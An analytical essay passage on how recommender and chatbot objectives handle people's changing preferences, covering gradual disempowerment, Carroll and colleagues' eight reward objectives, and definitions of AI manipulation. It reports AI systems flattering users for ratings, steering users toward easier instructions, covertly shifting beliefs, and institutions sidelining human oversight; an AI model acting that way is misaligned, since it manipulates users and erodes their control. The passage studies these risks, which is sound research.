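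Still, a publisher in the United States and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists believed them. The accounts also fit how the points worked. They are decent evidence that some organizations changed their posts in response to the ranking, but they don't show how many did or by how much.

The available figures don't clearly show what the ranking change did. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but that period began before the change, and people had plenty of other reasons to be angry. Traffic figures also don't fit the idea that the change simply rewarded outrage. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, compared with 13% for BuzzFeed. The new ranking favoured friends and family over publishers in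 general.

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied how widely local American parties' posts spread. According to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022), users shared local Republican parties' posts about 1.7 million times in the first half of 2019, twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more. The Republican rise began in autumn 2018, months after Zuckerberg's announcement, and Reuning and colleagues conclude only that the ranking change may have caused it. Their study measures reach, so it can't show whether either party changed its message or its aims.

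### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when institutions stop needing people. It argues that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people completely.

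The economy is their clearest example. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it and because she has money, usually from her own work. If AI does most of the work, less of the money goes to workers, so companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

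Competition makes it hard for companies to resist handing decisions to AI, even if none of them decides that people matter less. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets its AI systems decide faster. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary.

States could change in a similar way. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' labour less and has less reason to listen to them. Companies that have grown rich from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the economic change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might become richer for a while as they lose influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

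The argument doesn't depend on AI changing what people want or on any AI system seeking power. AI's influence on people could still make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states new ways to shape culture and so weaken resistance.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as getting a man to vote for a particular candidate, but badly for helping him decide whether that candidate would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so society gets better at the first kind of task faster than at the second. Police forces might learn to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they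 really will be getting richer for a time.

### Can institutions correct themselves?

Institutions often correct bad metrics. Facebook reduced the boost for reshared posts on civic and health topics in spring 2020, and in August 2021 it announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Child welfare workers in Colorado overruled scores they thought were wrong. Hospitals and schools replace targets when too many people learn to game them.

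Christiano accepts that this will work for a while, but he expects it to fail once systems become too complicated for people to understand and institutions need AI to design the corrections. The AI would then pursue some measurable idea of a good correction. The Facebook case partly supports both sides. Its data scientists found the problem within months, but the company took about three years to apply a broader fix to political posts, and senior managers had resisted changes that might reduce engagement. The delay seems to have come more from the company's priorities than from a failure to understand its software.

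*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does depend on AI becoming a good substitute for people in most kinds of work. If progress stalled before then, institutions would keep needing people, although they could still adopt bad targets. Rapid progress since their paper appeared makes it riskier to count on a stall, but it doesn't show that institutions will respond as they predict.

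There is little causal evidence on whether states would keep serving people whose labour they no longer need, because no modern economy has run without human labour. States with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison, since they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia doesn't let its people elect their government, while Norway remains a democracy with generous public services. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a state can keep serving people whose labour it needs less. But Norway's oil industry and government still employ people, who can strike or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that could replace these workers too.

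## Which of a person's changing preferences should set the goal

People can vote or strike to keep an institution serving what they want, but their wants may change. When an AI assistant helps to change them, it isn't obvious which version of the person it should serve. In a simple case, Alice told her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later tried to order some. Carroll and colleagues add that an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

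Whoever trains the assistant has to decide which Alice scores its behaviour.

### Eight ways to add up the scores

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Let r(t, θ) be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t, and θ_end at the end of the horizon. Σ is the sum over all steps. Because outcomes can involve chance, the system maximizes the expected total. As before, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

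| Objective | What the system maximizes | Why it seems sensible | Closest existing method | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning | Converts Bob to conspiracy theories |
| Final | Σ r(t, θ_end) | People judge better in hindsight | RLHF, if a step is one word | Converts Bob even sooner |
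| Initial | Σ r(t, θ₀) | Nothing to gain from changing the person | Long-horizon training on a fixed reward model | Locks people in, or makes them miserable |
| Natural-shift | Σ of r(t, θ), averaged over the states θ the person would probably be in at step t under π_noop | People would have changed anyway | Simulated recommenders in research | Serves a self who no longer exists |
| Constrained | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would be under π_noop | Rules out influence completely | None | Leaves little for a tutor or therapist to do |
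| Myopic | r(t, θₜ), one step at a time | No reason to invest in changing people | Most feeds, and RLHF if a step is one reply | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ*), for one chosen state θ* | Some states of mind are wiser than others | Methods that correct for people's biases | Someone has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum (explained below) | No version of the person should lose out | None | Often permits nothing |

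The matches with existing methods are rough. Carroll and colleagues assume, for instance, that the system can infer each person's state of mind from what it observes, whereas a real reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many moods. The researchers doubt that such a mixture would happen to strike the right balance between anyone's earlier and later selves.

RLHF appears twice because the objective it matches depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one reply, training considers only the next reply, which is myopic. If a step is one word, a rater judges the whole reply after it has affected her state of mind, which is closer to final reward.

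The timing of a company's questions can therefore determine which of a user's changing preferences count. A company that asks for a thumbs up or down after every message, then trains the chatbot to maximize the total rating over a conversation, approximates real-time reward. If it asks for one rating at the end of the conversation, it approximates final reward. If it interviews users beforehand and trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations, it approximates initial reward.

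Engineers still face the choice when they train a chatbot without a reward model. In direct preference optimization, they train the chatbot directly on raters' comparisons, and Keswani and colleagues point out that the chatbot implicitly absorbs the raters' preferences.

### What hindsight leaves out

Judging in hindsight is often reasonable. A teenager who hated learning to drive may be glad of it at 30, and most people would trust the 30-year-old's opinion. But final reward counts only the opinion the person holds at the end, no matter how the system shaped it.

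Under real-time reward, converting Bob became worthwhile only at the third step, but under final reward it is worthwhile immediately. If the system shows Bob one batch and stops, converted Bob rates that +100. If it does nothing, original Bob rates that +10. The total for converting Bob leaves out original Bob's objection because he no longer exists when the final rating is made.

Natural-shift reward avoids this by using the preferences Bob would have had without the system. But those preferences can also be out of date, because the system's recommendations may already have changed the user. For example, the reader disillusioned by one clickbait headline would otherwise still have clicked on 50% of clickbait and 30% of ordinary news, so natural-shift reward scores every step at those rates. Three clickbait headlines score 1.5 and three news stories score 0.9, so the system keeps recommending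 clickbait, even though the real reader would click on only about 0.7 of the three clickbait headlines.

### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life. (According to Wikipedia's *Derek Parfit*, Parfit tried to become a poet from an early age and gave up towards the end of adolescence.)

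Derek the unhappy poet rates each step of that life −10. To see how the objectives differ, suppose that a step is a year, that ambitious Derek rates each year as a poet +5, and that both Dereks rate a year without poetry 0.

| Who scores the ten years | Assistant leaves him alone | Assistant keeps him writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Derek throughout | 0 | +50 |
| Unhappy Derek throughout | 0 | −100 |
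| Whichever Derek exists at the start of each year | 0 | −85 |

Initial reward uses the top row, so the best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him for ten years, even though he dislikes nine of them. Natural-shift reward leads to the same policy because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone.

This undermines the main argument for initial reward, which is that the assistant has no reason to change Derek if its score ignores every change in him. The assistant gains nothing from his dislike of poetry, but giving him the life he originally wanted still causes that dislike and so moves him away from his original preference. Because the score ignores his later feelings, it gives the assistant no reason to stop.

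Real-time reward does better in Derek's case because it uses the bottom row, so the assistant leaves him alone. But the same objective turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial reward protects the original Bob but makes Derek miserable.

Under final reward, Carroll and colleagues list the best policy as encouraging Derek until the last step and then stopping. That makes sense if he regains his ambition once he stops writing. With the numbers above, he would then be ambitious at the final evaluation and score his nine years of poetry +45, whereas a Derek who was still writing would score his ten years −100.

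The assistant may not have been wrong to help Derek. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people do give up comfort for things they care about. Carroll and colleagues label the encouragement undesirable, but say readers may disagree with such labels. A good friend might well help Derek start, then notice in the second year that he had come to hate it. An assistant that scores all ten years by his original ambition would ignore that change.

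The assistant could instead make a new plan each year based on Derek's current preferences. Carroll and colleagues find that it would then encourage him while he is ambitious but leave him alone when he is unhappy. This is kinder, but if giving up poetry restores his ambition, the assistant will start encouraging him again, and he could spend his life starting and abandoning a career as a poet.

### Keeping people as they were

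Optimizing for initial reward can also stop people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them, the system would try to convert him back, because it still uses the scores he gave at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, the user of a therapy chatbot endorses unhealthy thought patterns when the company learns his preferences. The chatbot might encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

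A modified version of the video game Overcooked shows how a system might do this. A person and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also gets θ extra points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, where θ, from 0 to 1, is how much she likes delivering onions. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

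Suppose she starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. A soup is worth up to 26 points to her, but it would be worth up to 28 if she cared only about onions. Under real-time or final reward, the robot gains by blocking the plates until she gives up and delivers onions, which she then learns to like.

Under initial reward, the robot gains by keeping her away from the onions. One onion would move θ to 0.5, and she might then choose to spend more time on onions, which her original self doesn't value. In one scenario, she walks past the onions and could easily carry one to a pot, which would improve the team's score. But the robot blocks her, so she never discovers she might enjoy a different job.

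Regular retraining may not solve this, even though the company would learn the person's new preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone the system has locked in may ask to stay that way. A new survey of converted Bob, for example, would record that he wants more conspiracy theories. Retraining helps only if people still have some chance to change between rounds.

### Giving every version of the person a veto

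ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow influence without choosing one version of the person. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets this condition if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total when the person in state θ scores every step. In other words, every version of the person must consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing.

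Doing nothing always passes the first condition, so the objective adds a second, Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Neither condition compares one version's points with another's, as real-time reward does.

ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but both now and in either career, they would consider staying undecided the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career. It doesn't determine which one to encourage, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that rules for combining votes might help.

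In most cases, a person's selves don't all agree. Original Bob rejects conspiracy theories, so the system must do nothing. Tired Diana rejects the personal trainer's nudges, so the trainer must do nothing, even though energized Diana would be grateful. A single self's objection is enough to block an action, and the more ways a person could change, the more likely one of the resulting selves is to object.

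Some of the future selves that the test gives a veto may never exist. Suppose Bob, who has never believed a conspiracy theory, asks for a weekly email that debunks them. If the system made him a believer, he would hate the email. That future Bob counts as reachable as long as the system could convert him, even if it never will, so the email fails the test. The test would therefore allow the least help for people with the strangest possible future selves.

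ParetoUD can also allow influence that looks wrong. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than his target. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he will then drink two. ParetoUD allows this because every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one.

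But frightened Charlie is worse off by his own account. Before the influence, he scored his day −1 because he was one unit short of his target. Afterwards, he is one unit short of his new target and also anxious, so he scores the day −5. The veto doesn't prevent this because each Charlie compares the two amounts of water from within his own state of mind. Frightened Charlie is equally anxious with either amount, so his anxiety doesn't affect the comparison. Carroll and colleagues' claim that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self is true if harm means an outcome that some self ranks below inaction, but it doesn't cover the harm of becoming a more frightened self.

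### Whether lost desires still count

Philosophers were debating changing preferences long before chatbots were trained on them. They usually ask what a person has reason to do, or what makes her life go well. Answering either question would help a designer choose among the eight objectives, but it wouldn't settle what a company may do to that person.

Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. On this view, the assistant has no reason to keep Derek writing once his ambition has gone. The view doesn't rule out helping him start, because he still has the ambition at that point.

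Whether to help Derek start depends on how much his later unhappiness matters now. Carroll and colleagues describe two theories that Parfit discussed. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones, which is similar to initial reward. According to the self-interest theory, they should do what will be best for them in the long run. The problem with the present-aim theory is that a 20-year-old who doesn't care about being poor at 70 would have no reason to save. The self-interest theory avoids this problem but leaves open whether the ambitious Derek or the later, unhappy Derek decides what is best for him.

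In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument for his claim about lost desires. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying a person's past desires does affect her well-being, even after she has stopped having them. Suppose a woman spends her twenties trying to publish a novel and then loses interest. If a publisher accepts it when she is 50, many people would feel that her twenties had turned out better, even if she no longer cares.

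That intuition is weaker when the old desire has become an aversion. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, considers someone who in 2010 wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012, develops an aversion to it in 2011, and then has to climb it anyway. It's hard to see the climb as good for him. Derek's case is harder because the poet's life itself causes his aversion, whereas the climber's aversion came before the climb.

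Some desires can also depend on the person still having them later. A child who wants to visit a theme park next summer probably wants to go only if she still likes theme parks by then. Someone who wants her ashes scattered at sea wants it done even though she will no longer be able to want anything. A designer who could tell these kinds of desire apart would know which old instructions to drop. Alice clearly meant her order to refuse all future requests for junk food to hold when her mood changed, but she may not have meant it to hold if her values changed. A designer couldn't tell from a log of what she said which of the two had changed.

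### Grapes that were out of reach

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which form when people unintentionally adjust what they want to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of how well a society treats people, because a society could satisfy people by offering them less and letting their wants adjust.

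The same could happen on a video app that keeps offering football to a fan of Hungarian folk dance. She may decide that she never liked folk dance much, and under real-time reward the app would count her as satisfied. Natural-shift reward wouldn't necessarily help, because people also adapt without any AI. A girl whose school never let girls study physics may not want to study it, and a tutoring program that served only the preferences she would have had without the program would never suggest it.

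The strongest objection to discounting adaptive preferences is that adapting is often sensible. Someone who loses his sight and comes to love radio plays has adjusted to what is available, and it would be insulting to treat his enjoyment as a mistake. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether changing preferences are irrational. Elster distinguished unintentional adaptation from a deliberate effort to change one's own desires, but both can produce the same preferences. A person may also approve of her preferences on reflection, however they arose. Whether the origin of a preference should count against it depends partly on when influence is legitimate.

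### Choosing for someone you haven't become

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make some choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining how much they will enjoy each outcome. A person deciding whether to have a first child, for example, can't know beforehand what it will be like for her, and having the child may also change what she values.

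A common reply is that she could use the reports of the millions of people who have become parents to estimate how likely she is to be glad she did. An AI system with enough data might make that estimate better than she could. But even if a good forecast showed that she would be glad afterwards, and that converted Bob would be too, it wouldn't show why the later person's gladness should decide the matter.

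This problem also affects a popular test for nudges, the small changes to how choices are presented that governments use to steer people. A nudge passes if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. The philosopher Pettigrew, taking up a concern that Paul raised with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, points out that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. The test then has the same flaw as final reward. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew proposed a stricter test, in which people must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Their unambiguous desirability condition extends this idea to long sequences of actions.

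Asking for agreement at both times can leave a person with a choice she will regret. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and if she stays single she will prefer being married. If staying single counts as doing nothing, ParetoUD would rule out the marriage because, once married, she would prefer being single. She would then stay single and wish she had married.

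### Weighing the selves

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that a person should decide as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The person gives each self's utility a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. A past self might get much less weight than the present one.

For Derek, let w be the weight of his ambitious self and 1 − w the weight of his unhappy self. Ten years as a poet then score

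50w − 100(1 − w),

which is positive if w is more than two-thirds. This is more flexible than ParetoUD because no self has a veto. It can also explain why a mild later regret shouldn't cancel a lifelong ambition, while years of misery should.

The weights are hard to choose. Suppose Derek always gives his present self 70% and his other self 30%. At the start, ten years of poetry score 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = +5, so he becomes a poet. A year later, his present self is the unhappy one and gets the 70%. The remaining nine years now score 0.3 × 45 − 0.7 × 90 = −49.5, so he gives up. He followed the same reasonable rule both times, and he could have predicted from the start that his plan would fail. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem of inconsistent plans. They also suspect that the weights may count something twice, because original Bob's score for conspiracy theories could already include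 how much he cares about the happiness of the person he might become.

The weighted average also needs a common scale for comparing the selves, which ParetoUD does not. If future selves get weight, a system can raise the average by influencing the person to become very easy to please, so someone must decide whether a self that the system produced should get any weight.

### What a wiser person would want

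A designer could use an ideal version of the person instead of weighing the person's actual selves against each other. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. Carroll and colleagues note that the same idea can apply to a single person. Used this way, it is a form of privileged reward, with the ideal self as θ*.

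Appealing to an ideal self is attractive because it could treat Bob and Diana differently even though their scores are identical. It takes into account truth and self-understanding, which the scores leave out. A better-informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories, while a clearer-headed Diana might want the nudge.

However, nobody can ask this ideal self what it wants, and ordinary behaviour may not reveal its wishes, just as a losing move by Russell's chess player doesn't reveal what she wants. Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that, in general, a program can't learn people's biases from their behaviour alone. It needs assumptions about how they make mistakes, and those assumptions partly determine what it concludes they want.

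Even a perfect simulation might not give a single answer. If people construct many preferences as they answer questions, as Slovic argued, then the ideal Bob's wishes could depend on which facts he learned first or whom he talked to. The word "coherent" in Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" reflects the hope that such paths would converge. If they don't, whoever designs the extrapolation chooses among the possible ideal Bobs. And a system that found the right θ* could still push the real person away from it, as serving Derek's ambition does, because the ideal self would be judging a life that the real person, who is different, has to live.

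### Is there a ninth objective?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers therefore face a difficult trade-off between adding value conservatively and deciding for themselves which influence is acceptable.

The comparison supports this less evenly than the conclusion suggests. In the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through in full, they never label the result of constrained reward or ParetoUD as undesirable, and both objectives fail only by being too cautious. But the examples are mostly about harmful influence, so doing nothing usually looks wise. Examples of good tutors and therapists would show the drawbacks of caution much more clearly. Because θ includes beliefs, constrained reward could even stop a tutor from teaching anything that changed how a pupil judged things.

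Finding a flaw in each of eight objectives also doesn't prove that a ninth would have one. The comparison between Bob and Diana is a better argument, but it counts only against formulas that use nothing except the numbers. A formula could still work if it used more information, such as whether the system lied or what the person thought about being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description of each case, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. Their doubt is reasonable, but it concerns measurement, and a designer may be able to improve on these eight objectives without collecting everything.

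Formal work from 2026 has mostly extended the problem. Kanwal and Tran argue that if preferences have several layers, it is unclear which layer should be authoritative. Alice may want a burger and, at the same moment, want to be someone who doesn't eat burgers, so choosing the right time to ask her would not be enough. They recommend borrowing models of layered and changing preferences from economics, political science and decision theory.

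Tomašev and colleagues identify two ways in which designers assume that values don't change. Designers may fix one set of values as the target for everyone, or they may personalize an assistant and treat its current picture of each user as the target. Personalization doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant can have an up-to-date picture of preferences that it helped to produce. In the paper's simulations, circumstances determine which values are best, which in effect sets a privileged standard. Someone applying the model to real people would have to say where that standard comes from.

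Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Parents and teachers change what children want all the time, usually without proof that the change was optimal. Carroll and colleagues also note that countries hold elections even though theorems show that no method of combining preferences has every desirable property.

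This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect objective, but a weaker reason to expect AI systems to behave as well as a good friend. A friend who encouraged Derek would see how he was doing in the second year, and Derek could argue with her or avoid her. She would have only a few friends to influence and no score that rose when they changed. A chatbot may have millions of users and a training process that searches for whatever raises its ratings. The comparison with voting is also imperfect, because counting votes doesn't change what voters want. When one person has a lot of influence over another, people don't rely on good intentions alone. Therapists, for example, work under professional rules about what they may do to a patient, even if the patient would thank them for it afterwards.

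## When influence on a person's goals is acceptable

A therapist may help a patient lose his fear of crowds, but most people would object if she did it by lying to him, even if the lie worked and he thanked her. They would accept the result but object to her method. Considering the method could also distinguish Bob from Diana. Their scores are identical, but feeding someone conspiracy theories is a very different way to change a person from nudging someone to exercise.

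### Manipulation without a manipulator

Definitions of manipulation are meant to identify which methods of influence are wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) sorts these definitions by four ingredients: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on AI systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to. A nephew who flatters a rich aunt to get into her will does so deliberately, but a chatbot may flatter its users only because flattery raised its ratings in training, and it isn't clear that the chatbot has any purpose at all.

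A system can have an incentive to change people without having a mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one that could affect assistants. If an assistant's total score depends on how well it carries out instructions, it could raise its score by persuading users to give it easier ones. A system can also manipulate people without any incentive to do so. Language models learn from novels and web pages, which contain plenty of manipulative dialogue, and may reproduce it even when that doesn't raise their score.

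Intent is harder to apply. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition makes no claim about a machine's mind and does not excuse its designers. Hal Ashton, one of the researchers, has a more detailed definition inspired by criminal law. A system intends a result if it had other options, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. A video app that keeps someone watching until 3 a.m. clearly meets three of these conditions. It is less clear whether the app foresaw the result, because many programs contain no explicit forecast that an engineer could inspect.

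Engineers could instead change what the system's actions achieve and see whether it adapts. For example, they could retrain a chatbot with flattery no longer raising its ratings and check whether it stops flattering. This resembles the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed for user tampering, and it can distinguish a settled strategy from a line the chatbot happened to copy from a novel.

Harm matters most to the person affected, but judging it raises the problem of changing preferences again. On one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. She may judge that differently before and after her preferences change. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but their definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn, even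 if the pupils had asked for its help.

### Influence that people don't notice

The most influential account of manipulation, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. People who discover that they have been manipulated feel tricked. Unlike manipulation, persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes the alternatives, usually happen in the open.

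Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation gives sensible results for nudges. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, since it informs people openly. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it works through a bias that diners don't notice. They add that this placement may still be justified if the benefit is large enough, so calling something manipulative doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

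Part of this definition still works for an AI system without clear intentions. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged drug use in the few simulated users who seemed gullible and gave the others good advice. A tester can observe that the chatbot exploited a weakness and doesn't need to decide whether it meant to.

Covertness is harder to establish because almost everyone is ignorant of something about the systems they use. A viewer may not know that a program ranks her videos, what score it maximizes, or how a year of its recommendations has changed her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt there is a general answer to which kind of ignorance matters. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may also lead them to say yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an AI system covertly steers people towards an objective hidden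 from them. This definition suits experiments in which researchers give an advice chatbot a secret goal. It suits a commercial chatbot less well if the company openly says that it trains on users' ratings. Users may then know the objective and still not notice how it has changed the advice.

Awareness may not be enough to make influence acceptable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call an influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if they know but don't agree. Neither term fits a man who knows that autoplay keeps him up at night and wishes it didn't, since he can close the app at any time and so isn't being coerced in the usual sense. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) accept that a system can manipulate someone who knows exactly how it works. *Strengthening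 the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can sometimes backfire. That seems right, since hiding an influence is good evidence that people would have refused it, but people can also be influenced openly in ways they don't want.

Philosophers also disagree about how manipulation relates to autonomy, or people's control over their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology makes them less autonomous. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) worry about people whose values change without their noticing as they talk to an AI, alienating them from who they are. They consider this a problem even without manipulation. Aboodi replies that it is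 a problem only if manipulation caused it, and that concern about authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

### Legitimate value change

A test for manipulation can at best identify influence to avoid. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI developers also have a duty to leave room for legitimate changes in people's values, so their systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She reasons that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

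Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley gets a lot of jazz videos from a recommender and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't explain why Elsa's case looks wrong.

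Ammann suggests that the difference is how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could do this throughout, while the cult made it very hard for Elsa. Finley's case is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to keep watching, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz, and a recommender can encourage compulsive viewing.

An assistant that serves only a person's present values fails them, and so does one that treats every change in those values as the new standard. Suppose a man has never thought about how farmers keep hens. A shopping assistant that serves only his present values will buy the cheapest eggs every week and has no reason to mention the hens. People have often been wrong about right and wrong, so they have good reason to leave themselves room to learn. But an assistant that treats every change as the new standard could gain by changing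 a person's values itself.

Ammann offers self-direction as a starting point, but some ordinary changes fit it badly. Having a child can transform what a parent values, and nobody can stop that change halfway. People can also direct themselves somewhere terrible through a series of small, free choices, as many gamblers do.

### Wanting to want something

Designers could ask people which changes they would welcome. Ashton and Franklin argue that tracing the causes of a change is not enough, because a recommender can cause both welcome and unwelcome ones. They would have it learn people's meta-preferences, which can concern several things:

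- a preference someone has now, as when she enjoys a film but wishes she didn't;
- a preference she might have later (one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them);
- the way her preferences change, as when she would happily learn to love opera from a friend but not from an advert.

If a recommender could predict its effects on users, it could ask for their consent first, much as film classifications warn people about a film's content before they watch it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend there next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval given after reflection is often called reflective endorsement.

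Meta-preferences supply information that the scores for Bob and Diana lack. If Diana says on a rested Sunday that she wants her trainer to push her when she is tired, a trainer who nudges her on Tuesday is respecting her own wish. Asking people about their meta-preferences has limits even when they answer honestly. A company that earns money from time spent on its app has a reason to ignore users who want to spend less time there. Some meta-preferences also don't deserve help, such as a swindler's wish to stop feeling sorry for his victims.

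### When the system shaped the approval too

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their ordinary preferences with their approval. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable, but nobody knows how hard they are to change.

Suppose a company asks a user whether she approves of her new taste. The system may have shaped her approval, so the company asks whether she approves of how she came to approve. The system may have shaped that answer too, along with her answer to any further question. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, signs of distorted beliefs were associated with higher ratings, so approval can be high even when a system may have misled people.

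Still, this regress can't make every endorsement worthless. Parents, teachers and friends shape everyone's standards, so if outside influence disqualified a judgement, nobody's judgement would count. Optimizers pose a particular danger because a system that changed a person's preference may also have shaped her opinion of the change, and may score higher when she approves. Useful replies therefore use evidence that the system's score did not help produce.

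Influence on people's goals can be acceptable if they consent to it before they use the system. But a person can't fully imagine what a transformative change will be like, and a company can't describe effects that it can't predict. Even the large X experiment found average differences of only a few percentage points, so no one could have used it to predict how a particular user's opinions would change. Consent also comes too late for people who have used a recommender since childhood. And if earlier consent is binding, it can hold people to a choice they would no longer make.

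Reversibility lets people undo an influence they consented to by mistake, but only if they can still want to undo it. After his conversion, Bob could stop watching conspiracy theories whenever he liked, but he doesn't want to. Designers also shouldn't treat permanence as a sign of manipulation, since people hope that much of what they learn will last.

Exposure to rival views tests whether a new preference survives a good argument against it. Even settled beliefs can change. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. But a system that chooses the opposing arguments could choose weak ones. Opposing views can also harden people's opinions, as Bail and colleagues found on social media.

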